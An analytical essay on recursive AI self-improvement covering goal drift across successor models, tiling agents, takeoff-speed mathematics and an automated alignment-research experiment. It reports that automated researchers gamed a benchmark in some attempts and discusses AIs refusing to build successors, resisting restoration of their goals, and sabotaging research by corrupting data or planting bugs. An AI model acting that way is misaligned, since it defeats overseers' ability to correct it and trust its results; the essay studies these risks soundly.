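Hanson makes a point that suggests another answer, though he did not intend it as one. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he warns against relying on powerful insights, because some systems are just "a mass of details" that people have to master. He thought the record of past insights in AI was not encouraging. But if progress in AI consists mostly of details, it suits a tireless system with modest abilities, which could work through small changes one at a time. A small change is usually easier to test than a new theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find them in a reasonable time.

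### Building AI without understanding it

In 2008 Yudkowsky criticized people who hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. His post "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, opens with a conversation in which a man says neural networks are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky replies that not knowing how an AI works is bad, and that ignorance can't be what makes it work.

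The post lists five plans for getting around the need to understand intelligence:

- buy a computer as powerful as the human brain and run the most advanced neural networks on it
- wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet
- program a huge number of common-sense facts into a computer
- scan a human brain and duplicate its parts
- evolve an AI with a vast amount of computing power

Yudkowsky compared such plans to hitting the problem with a really big rock. He knew someone who insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and arrive as soon as people were willing to spend it. He also compared the field to alchemy, whose practitioners memorised what they could do with acid and didn't know there was a chemistry to discover.

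He granted that duplicating the brain or evolving an AI would eventually work, although evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He did not say the same about running neural networks on a powerful computer, the plan closest to what AI developers later did.

This seems to conflict with the 2013 paper, which uses natural selection as proof that a process with no understanding can produce intelligence. The two are easier to reconcile if the post is mainly about what people were justified in expecting. Yudkowsky wrote that the belief that people could build AI without understanding it was "not necessarily false", but he objected that those who held it had no grounds for confidence that their plans would succeed or that the resulting AI would behave well. For all they knew, it might "go out and slaughter orphans". He could consistently think it foolish to count on such a plan and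 still fear that it would work.

Readers disagree about whether this excuses Yudkowsky. One argued that the post conveys extreme scepticism about neural networks and was wrong in substance. Another noticed that when the man said neural networks solved problems, Yudkowsky didn't deny it. A third pointed out that the procedure that trains today's networks involves no understanding of intelligence and needs huge amounts of data and computing power. That fits the milder claim that building intelligence without understanding it is inefficient.

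Yudkowsky has since conceded a good deal. In the MIRI article he said he would not have predicted AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains. In 2021 he wrote that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had advanced much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. In 2023 he said OpenAI's GPT-4 had gone further than he had expected the approach to go, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

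These concessions strengthen the argument about flawed AI. Developers have repeatedly built more capable systems without a theory of intelligence and without being able to read the systems they already had, so neither flaw has prevented improvement so far. If Anyone Builds It accepts that recent progress came from "growing" AIs, after years of failed attempts to understand intelligence. It still maintains that people could understand intelligence in principle, and gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose programmers wrote the code by hand and can explain every part of it. But the supplement treats that understanding mainly as something people need to build a superintelligence safely. It warns that scaling something like ChatGPT all the way to superintelligence would be an extremely bad idea, a warning that matters only if the attempt might succeed.

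## What happens to errors and goals over many generations

An AI that builds its successor can pass on faults in its abilities and its goals. Faults in ability tend to show up as crashed code or lower scores than the previous model's, and developers discard the changes that caused them. Faults in goals are more likely to persist over many generations because they may not affect any score. For example, a model that writes excellent training code because its developers want it to will score the same as one that writes identical code for some other reason.

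The made-up AI from the last section proposes 100 changes per generation and keeps about nine of them. Suppose one change in fifty also shifts the successor's goals slightly, and this shift doesn't affect ability. These changes pass the test as often as any others. After twenty generations the AI has kept about 185 changes and more than doubled its ability, and three or four of those changes have altered its goals.

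In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib describes a real experiment in which a fault of this kind went unnoticed. Researchers trained an AI in a virtual world to open locked chests. Each chest took one key, and the AI earned a reward only for opening chests. The training world always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy, and an AI that wanted keys would have looked just like one that wanted to open chests. When the researchers moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were worthless, it collected every key before it opened the last chest.

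Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Salib's other example is humanity. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, but people ended up wanting food and sex, and kept wanting them after Darwin explained where those wants came from.

### Values that drift and then freeze

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expected that, by default, researchers with "shallow insights" would build an AI that becomes able to improve itself haphazardly. Its changes would be improvements on balance, but some might shift its goals, which he called value drift. Eventually the AI would become capable enough to guarantee the effects of a change before making it, and at that point its values would freeze for good.

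An AI's goals eventually stop changing because it judges possible successors by the goals it has now, and a successor with different goals will usually do worse by that standard. Once the AI can hold its goals fixed, it has a reason to do so, even if they arose by accident a few generations earlier. People who wanted to restore the original goals would then be working against the AI.

What an AI counts as a flaw depends on the goals it already has, so greater intelligence would not necessarily lead it to mend goals that had gone wrong, though some people hope it would. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, accepts that an AI able to improve itself probably would fix its flaws, but not necessarily in ways that people would like. Similarly, a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined need not become any kinder.

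Yudkowsky contrasted this with the case he wanted, in which the builders understand deeply how the AI works and the AI never makes a change that might alter its goals. The builders' guarantee has to hold through a billion successive changes. It covers the criterion by which the AI searches for actions, but not the actions' effects on the world. This is narrower than a guarantee about those effects but more feasible, since a computer chip is far more predictable than the world outside it.

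Both cases assume that an AI can eventually guarantee that its changes to itself will preserve its values. Nobody knows how to do this for a neural network. If it stays impossible, the values will keep drifting as long as the AI keeps building successors.

### The arithmetic of a billion changes

Suppose that each change has a probability p of spoiling the AI's goals, and that whether one change does so has no bearing on the others. The goals then survive n changes with probability

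(1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a single change makes the AI lose its goals, is one in a billion, the goals have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a billion changes. To raise that to 99 percent, p has to be about one in 100 billion.

| Risk at each change | Goals survive 20 changes | 1,000 changes | 1 billion changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 36% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 0.004% | almost never |
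| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 90% | almost never |
| 1 in a billion | almost always | almost always | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | almost always | almost always | 99% |

Ordinary testing cannot show that a risk is as low as those at the bottom of the table. To be 95 percent confident that something fails less than once in a billion times, a tester needs about three billion trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble the situations the AI will face later.

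An AI that edits its own code line by line could plausibly make a billion changes on the way to superintelligence. If each generation is a newly trained model, twenty generations may be enough. If the risk of the goals changing were one in 2,000 per generation, they would stay intact through all twenty 99 percent of the time. But training a new model sets every number in the network afresh, so the risk per generation is probably much higher than the risk from a small edit.

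The formula's weak point is its assumption that failures are independent. Developers would probably check every generation in much the same way, so any blind spot in their method would recur each time. If each of twenty steps carries an independent 1 percent risk of failure, the goals stay intact 82 percent of the time. If the method instead works either for every generation or for none, and there is a 1 percent chance that it works for none, the goals stay intact 99 percent of the time.

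The formula also treats goals as either intact or ruined, but they might shift a little at a time. If each generation moves them by one unit in a random direction, twenty generations typically move them between four and five units. They move twenty units if every shift goes the same way, which could happen, for instance, if the tests always favoured answers that please the tester.

Repair would change the result more than anything else. If people undo half of the accumulated shift after each generation, the total never exceeds two units, even if every generation adds a one-unit shift in the same direction and no matter how many generations there are. To do this, people need a record of the intended goals that doesn't drift along with the AI, and a way to measure how far the AI has moved from them.

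### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for a way to avoid adding risk at every step. They turned to mathematical proof because, if the axioms are true, a billion proofs are no riskier than one. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

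Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goals, and it is considering a successor that works the same way. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a more capable successor will do things the agent never thought of. The agent needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true.

Since the successor uses the same axioms, the agent would have to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. But the logician Martin Löb showed that a formal system can prove a statement of the form "if there is a proof that the bridge will hold, then it will hold" only when it can already prove that the bridge will hold. The agent can therefore vouch for the successor's conclusions only where it could have proved them itself. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

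Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this for agents that reason by logic, but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities. Yudkowsky conceded that the work was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared the work to describing how a computer with unlimited processing power would play perfect chess. The description doesn't produce a working chess program, but anyone who can't give that description is confused about chess.

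A commenter objected that there are so many possible models of a self-improving AI that any one of them is unlikely to be relevant, and he suggested the Chinese economy as another candidate. Yudkowsky replied that researchers have to start by formalising something, because only then can they state exactly what their formalism fails to do.

Löb's theorem turned out to be less of a barrier than it first appeared. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketches proofs that certain agents would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that an agent's success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks, and that its separate decisions already fit together well. The paper calls the simplest version of the second assumption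 "bold and unjustifiable", and says such theorems have a long way to go before they offer much practical advice.

To prove that a goal will survive, somebody first has to write it down, and nobody can read a goal off the billions of numbers in today's networks.

### Would an AI refuse to build its successor?

An AI could decline to build a successor if it understood that the successor might not share its goals. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and funds AI safety work, described this as the AI's own version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. He was responding to Yudkowsky's remark that even von Neumann might hesitate to rewrite himself.

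Salib turns this into a case against self-improvement. He imagines an AI that was rewarded for making paper clips and came to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same rewards, but the successor finds casting more efficient and comes to value that instead. By its own standards, the older AI has built a dangerous rival. Making exact copies may not help either, because if the AI's goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself, every copy is a competitor.

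Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning what it builds. He expects recognition first and alignment last, because most people can follow the argument about risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI would then understand the risk before it could improve itself, and so would have a reason not to. He predicts that AI will plateau at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

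He also considers the orders in which alignment comes before self-improvement, which look dangerous because the AI could improve itself without pausing. He argues that these orders are likely only if alignment is fairly easy, in which case people should manage it too.

The argument applies to an AI with lasting goals that a successor could frustrate. A model that aims only to finish its current task has no such goals to protect. Another model might explain the danger when asked but not connect it with the training code it is writing. Salib excludes systems that have no picture of their own goals and that people use as tools to improve AI. He calls them a serious danger but does not count them as self-improving. This is a large exception to the argument about flawed AI, because a succession of such tools could also lead to superintelligence.

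People may also order the AI to do the work. If it refuses, they can retrain it or use another model. If an AI expects its makers to replace it anyway, refusing won't save its goals, and it might preserve more of them by helping to design the replacement. Salib recognises that people would keep trying, and suggests that a few capable AIs might cooperate to stop them by corrupting data or planting bugs in research code. That could slow improvement, but people would already have lost an important part of their control over those AIs.

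Refusal would also have to be almost universal, because if only some AIs refuse to build successors, the next generation comes from the others.

Readers of Salib's argument pointed out that an AI could limit itself to milder changes, such as using faster processors or making temporary copies and deleting them when they finish a task. Salib answers some of this in the 2024 paper, arguing that large groups of copies may behave in ways that no member intends, that better hardware might require a chip factory that people would notice, and that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. These are reasons for an AI to be careful, but they don't show that it would stop changing itself. A series of changes that each look safe could still add up to a large change in its goals.

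### Training on a model's own output

Ability can also deteriorate over generations if nothing removes the errors. In 2023 and 2024, many researchers worried about "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. In the best-known demonstration, published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each new generation of a small language model on text written by the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits.

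A bell curve shows how this happens. Each generation, we draw 100 random samples from the curve, estimate its variance from them, and use the estimated curve to draw the next 100. Small batches tend to miss rare values. With the simplest estimate, the variance shrinks by an average of 1 percent per generation, to about 37 percent of its original value after 100 generations.

The damage came largely from discarding the original data. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse when each generation's output was added to the human text instead of replacing it. Developers can also filter the output. If a model writes a hundred programs and trains only on those that run correctly, the check adds information that the model's own writing could not supply.

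By 2026, researchers were using models' own output to correct their behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems devise ways to train better behaviour into other models. About 74 percent of the methods used text generated by the model being trained, and the rules forbade copying from a stronger model. The paper also cites a finding that one way of using a model's own output, consistency training, can reinforce bad tendencies the model already has. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant details of a prompt change.

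### An attempt at repair by AI

The experiment is also some of the best evidence on whether imperfect AI can repair flaws left by earlier training. Two of its three authors work with Anthropic, and the automated researchers ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The team chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They read existing research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and saw one another's results before trying again.

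For each benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The team combined the three to five results for each failure with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 40 percent but a geometric mean of zero, so an automated researcher could not score well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

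For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose to test further also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the automated researchers worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Evidently, goals, or at least behaviour, can respond to selection as ability does, provided people have several good measures of what they want.

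The team also paid 28 human researchers to propose methods and gave each up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the humans tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the machines, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

A smaller trial more closely resembled a chain of successors. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65 percent in an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The best method used only about 2,400 examples, though the early version had already received some alignment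 training. Sonnet 5 worked on a more capable model because people told it to. This counts somewhat against Salib's prediction, although Sonnet 5 was improving the model's behaviour and not its ability.

A monitor found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which one of them called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, they imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. But these systems were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Opus 4.8 had been through Anthropic's alignment training before it tried to align anything else. The results are therefore weak evidence about what an AI with seriously wrong goals would do if asked to repair another.

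People also defined good behaviour in every trial. Automated researchers have no target for fixing a failure that nobody has thought to measure, and it may first become serious in a more capable successor. Even known failures may be slow to fix if they appear only during days of independent work, because each attempt then takes days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than ability, where feedback is easier to get, and that the gap could widen with each generation.

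## When self-improvement speeds up and when it dies out

An AI could keep building better successors and still improve very little overall if each gain is smaller than the last or takes longer to find. In December 2008, the day after he defined FOOM, Yudkowsky argued that anything between a quick stall and an explosion was unlikely. He began with two equations.

Suppose a team puts constant effort into improving something, and the improvements don't get harder to find. Its quality y then rises in a straight line with time t:

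y = mt

Here m is the improvement per year. If the thing that improves also does the improving, the speed at which y rises depends on y itself:

dy/dt = my

If y starts at 1, the solution is y = e^(mt). This is compound growth, as in the bond example.

Yudkowsky did not expect AI to follow the second equation either. Computer chips had improved exponentially while largely unchanged human brains did the research. He thought "it would be really odd if it stayed exponential" once the improving computers took over the research. He expected a closed loop either to die out, because improvements fail to yield further improvements, or to go FOOM. A gradual takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate for the AI to "fly through the soft takeoff keyhole".

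### How narrow is the keyhole?

One reader called this a false dichotomy. In Yudkowsky's equation, m can take any value, so there is no keyhole value and no line between fast and slow. For example, y doubles every 17 years if m is 0.04 and every nine weeks if m is 4.

The reader is right about that equation, but Yudkowsky's claim concerns departures from it. A slightly more general version makes them visible:

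dy/dt = m × y^p

When p is 1, this is the equation above. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, doublings get shorter and y reaches infinity on a definite date, which nothing real can do. Steady exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, so the keyhole exists to that extent.

Missing it makes surprisingly little difference at first, though. The table starts y at 1 and sets m at 0.04 a year.

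| p | Each doubling, compared with the last | y after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 29 |
| 1 | the same | 55 |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 165 |

The curve for p = 1.1 reaches infinity, but only in year 250. For the first century, all three curves describe a soft takeoff, with decades of visible steps. If m is 4 instead of 0.04, the same growth takes one year instead of a hundred, and people would have little time to respond even where p is 0.9. So p determines whether the process speeds up, and m determines how fast it starts. A soft takeoff is compatible with a much wider range of values for both than Yudkowsky's keyhole allows.

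Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could call one particular course of takeoff unlikely when he had said that nobody could predict a takeoff's course quantitatively. He answered that astronomers can estimate the size of the small region the asteroid Apophis would have to pass through to hit the Earth without knowing exactly where it will go. As in his argument about a week and a century, he thought the speeds that humans find comfortable were a small part of the possible range.

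The reader replied that AI doesn't start from a random point in that range. Humans do all the early work, possibly for many years, and afterwards the AI still relies on the human economy to build its parts. This seems a good answer for the first years of a takeoff, but it is weaker later, when AI does most of the work.

### Fermi's pile

The multiplication factor k, the ratio of each gain to the one before it, comes from nuclear physics. Yudkowsky explains it in his 2013 paper using the example of the first self-sustaining artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a rackets court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942.

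The team had built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms or escape from the pile. Each neutron leads to an average of k neutrons in the next generation. Adding bricks raised k, because a neutron had more chances to hit something before it escaped. Fermi had calculated that the chain reaction would sustain itself between the 56th and 57th layers, so the team inserted cadmium-covered rods to absorb neutrons, then slowly pulled one out.

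Each time they moved the rod, the neutron level rose and then flattened. That is how a process with k below 1 behaves. One stray neutron leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and the total comes to

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

At k = 0.9 each stray neutron produces ten in total, and at k = 0.99 it produces a hundred. The same formula gives the limit for Yudkowsky's compiler that runs out of time. Its k was one fifth, which turned a 20 percent speed-up into 25 percent. A process that cannot sustain itself may therefore still multiply an initial gain many times if k is close to 1.

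At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and k reached 1.0006. This time the level kept rising instead of flattening, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. That was long enough for 14 doublings, or about a 16,000-fold increase.

With k at 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations. If that many generations fit into two minutes, the average one lasts about a tenth of a second. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, come straight from the splitting atom and take far less time than that. But about 0.6 percent are delayed. They come out later, when the fragments of the atom break down, and they greatly lengthen the average generation. Without them, the pile would have had a k of 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200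 times as fast.

Two processes with the same k can therefore run at very different speeds, depending on how long a generation takes. For an AI, a generation is the time between finding an improvement and using it to find the next. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, for example by rewriting its software or getting access to more computers. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories for every gain would be more like the pile in Chicago. Today's method, in which each generation requires training a new model, falls in between.

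Yudkowsky did not offer the pile as evidence about AI, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He also noted that an AI has an advantage over the pile because it may look for ways around whatever is slowing it down, while uranium bricks will not push a cadmium rod back out. Fermi could calculate k before he built the pile, but nobody can do this for an AI.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky describes three scenarios for the growth of AI, according to whether k is below 1, just above 1 or far above it.

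In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. The argument for this is that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each further step in performance. By this argument, an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself would gain only log(w). If each doubling of w adds one unit of gain, a thousand units of work bring a gain of 9.97. If the AI adds this gain to its work and tries again, the gain rises only to 9.98, and further rounds make almost no difference.

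In this scenario, engineers can build an AI as capable as John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, and a million such AIs accomplish only a little more than one. Hiring people is cheaper than running the AIs. Chip makers stop building new factories because faster chips aren't much more useful than the old ones.

Chess offers some evidence on whether returns are logarithmic. One of Yudkowsky's readers observed that people who spend steadily more time studying chess seem to rise steadily in rank, while a search program usually needs exponentially more time for the same rise. Yudkowsky found this natural, because IBM's Deep Blue searched through raw sequences of moves, while Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, searched through patterns he had learned. On this view, logarithmic returns are a feature of crude search, and a designer who understands the problem avoids them. This is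 a problem for the argument that a flawed AI could build its way to superintelligence, because an AI that understands little and relies on trying many changes is closer to Deep Blue than to Kasparov, and so is the kind of researcher most likely to stop improving itself.

The "intelligence combustion" has k slightly above 1. The world economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they discover, and for many decades it has grown roughly exponentially, without collapsing or exploding. Replacing some of those people with machines might not change the pattern. In this scenario, no single AI would matter much in an economy of more than seven billion people, so AI would take over the world's mental work gradually and growth would speed up as it did. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who expected the economy eventually to double in somewhere between a month and a year, which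 is far faster than today but would leave people some chance to react.

In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 for gains that the AI can use promptly. In a nuclear weapon, k may be about 2.3, which nuclear engineers consider vastly more than 1. Yudkowsky mainly argues that economic history is a poor guide, because the people who invented farming, science and computers could not use those inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. He adds that if evolution's returns had fallen steeply, getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans might have taken ten times as long as reaching *Homo erectus*, and it did not. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified".

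The first half of that argument gives a reason to expect an AI's k to be higher than humanity's, but it doesn't show how much higher, and the difference between combustion and explosion depends entirely on that. The evidence from evolution is weaker, because natural selection may have found better brain designs at a steady pace for reasons that don't apply to engineers who train neural networks.

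### Returns to research

Economists have a version of the question that people can try to answer with data. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* treats AI that improves AI as one positive feedback loop among many, and examines when such loops produce accelerating growth. The bond is one such loop, but its growth never accelerates. In the economists' version, the outcome depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

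*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy model to show why this number matters. A fixed stock of computers runs one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, software becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the 6 papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

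If the second doubling instead takes 3 papers and the third 4.5, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months. They keep getting shorter, and the model reaches infinity after 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. But because the workforce doubles each time, the doublings get shorter if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two, and longer if it grows by more.

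In general, let S be software efficiency and R the research done so far, so that

S = R^r

To double S, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one. If AI systems do the research and the computers stay the same, the pace of research is proportional to S, so twice as many researchers share the work. The time for each doubling, as a multiple of the time for the last, is

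2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, this equals 1 and growth is exponential. In the next table, the first doubling takes six months, which is about what Eth and Davidson estimate for recent human-led progress.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Mathematical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 59 months | 27 years | none |
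| 1 | the same | 30 months | 5 years | none |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 24 months | 38 months | 55 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 17 months | 20 months | just over 20 months |

A "fizzle" in this model is milder than Yudkowsky's, in which the total gain has a ceiling because k is below 1. When r is below 1, software keeps improving forever, but ever more slowly. The first few doublings can still be fast. Eth and Davidson expect that AI able to do all of AI research might immediately shorten the doubling time to a month or two, because developers could run so many copies of it. If the doubling time started at one month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months even with an r of only 0.7. If superintelligence is a few doublings away, an AI could reach it during a fizzle.

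Like Yudkowsky, Eth and Davidson think growth is unlikely to stay exactly exponential, but they suggest that people could keep it close to exponential. They compare this to the Covid pandemic, when governments imposed restrictions as cases rose and lifted them as cases fell. People might likewise put obstacles in the way of AI research when it seemed too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow.

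### Why the curve ends early

The limits in the last column are the dates on which the formula gives infinity. Real progress would depart from the formula well before then. At r = 2, the tenth doubling takes about eight days, the twentieth about six hours and the thirtieth eleven minutes, which leaves no time to run experiments or train a model.

A fixed set of chips can also support only a limited amount of useful thinking, however good the software. At that physical limit, r would be zero because more research would bring no further gain. So r has to fall at some point, and progress starts to slow when r drops below 1.

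Suppose r starts at 2 and falls by 0.1 with each doubling. Over the first 27 months, the time per doubling falls from six months to about six weeks, and software improves about 1,000-fold. The doublings then slow down, and the sixteenth takes a year. By the time the explosion ends, software is more than 30,000 times as efficient as it was at the start.

How far an explosion could go depends on the distance between the first fully automated AI researcher and the physical limit. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think this distance is short. Humans were the first species on Earth capable of science, and are presumably not the most intelligent possible. Training such an AI would also probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that training methods could improve a lot. They infer that an explosion is more likely if automated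 research arrives early, because r will have had less time to fall.

### What mistakes do to the curve

The same arithmetic shows that if an AI makes mistakes at a constant rate, they delay an explosion but don't prevent it. Suppose half of the AI's work is useless because its code fails or its experiments mislead it. Research then accumulates at half the speed and every doubling takes twice as long, but the ratio between one doubling time and the next stays the same. With r = 2, the first doubling takes a year instead of six months, and the limit moves from about 20 months to 41.

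Mistakes that get worse from one generation to the next can turn an explosion into a fizzle. If each doubling of software efficiency also cuts the useful share of the work by a fifth, each doubling takes 1.25 times as long, relative to the one before, as it otherwise would. At r = 1.2, doublings that would have become 11 percent shorter each time become 11 percent longer instead. At r = 2, they still become 12 percent shorter. The argument that a flawed AI could build its way to superintelligence therefore holds even if the AI is fairly unreliable, as long as testing keeps its mistakes from building up.

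### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe AI doing all of AI research, so the estimates come from human research. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort put into it has grown. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published new techniques for this in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Eth and Davidson collected the estimates below, mostly from Epoch AI's analyses.

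| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for true-or-false logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

For image recognition, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and got a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure in the table, 4, is much rougher. It is the yearly improvement in typical algorithms for large problems, 28 percent, divided by the yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7 percent.

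Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from better ways of using a finished model, and new abilities count as well as lower costs. Each of these two adjustments could raise r by as much as a factor of two, so their best guess for AI software is about 1 to 4. But all the data come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. With hardware held fixed, they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, it takes 29 percent less time.

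Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill make a larger correction in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. When they measured research effort by counting published papers, their central estimates of r were above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. They also measured it more directly, using OpenAI's staff and spending from 2022 to 2025. Computing budgets grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training language models about threefold. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, r is about 0.96.

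If two thirds of the effort depends on computing power, and computing power stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows, the extra researchers contribute only through the remaining third. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, which puts all of them below 1. Eth and Davidson had roughly halved theirs, hoping AI researchers would find ways to learn more from fewer or smaller experiments. Whether software alone can cause an explosion depends largely on which correction is closer to the truth.

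The data behind these estimates are poor. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which let information bypass layers of a network and owed much to work on images. OpenAI's staff figures leave out the academics whose results it uses. Research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies, so including academics would tend to raise r. Researchers also have only an average rate of software progress, so they have to assume the rate was constant, although models trained to reason at length may have sped progress up.

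The model also has a gap, since it treats better software as a larger number of equally capable researchers. Even an unlimited supply of copies of GPT-2, the barely coherent OpenAI model of 2019, would achieve very little, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one much better researcher is worth. Ho and Whitfill think this could raise or lower r.

More elaborate forecasts have the same weakness. A critic of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, complained that half the inputs to one of its main estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The critic worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence, but accepted that crude estimates can be useful when nothing better exists, as long as their crudeness is clearly stressed.

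An r below 1 would also not mean that progress stalls, because hardware will probably keep improving. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. If r is 0.7 and developers use the new chips to run more AI researchers, software in the simple model settles into steady growth of about 8.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every four months. Software keeps growing at this pace, without accelerating indefinitely, for as long as computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

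## What could slow self-improvement down

The curves in the last section assume that AI does all of the research and never has to wait. In practice, people still do part of the work, experiments need scarce chips, and training a large model takes months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) lists these, along with diminishing returns, among the frictions that work against runaway progress. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, co-wrote the paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. They think automated research could overcome the frictions, but they call the evidence preliminary and in some cases indirect.

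### Steps left to people

Suppose AI takes over a share a of the work in a research project and does it s times as fast, while people do the rest at their old pace. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does 80 days' worth of a 100-day project ten times faster, that work takes 8 days, but the other 20 days of work remain. The project then takes 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if AI did 90 days' worth instantly, the other 10 days of work would remain, so the project would be only ten times as fast.

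| Share AI does | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
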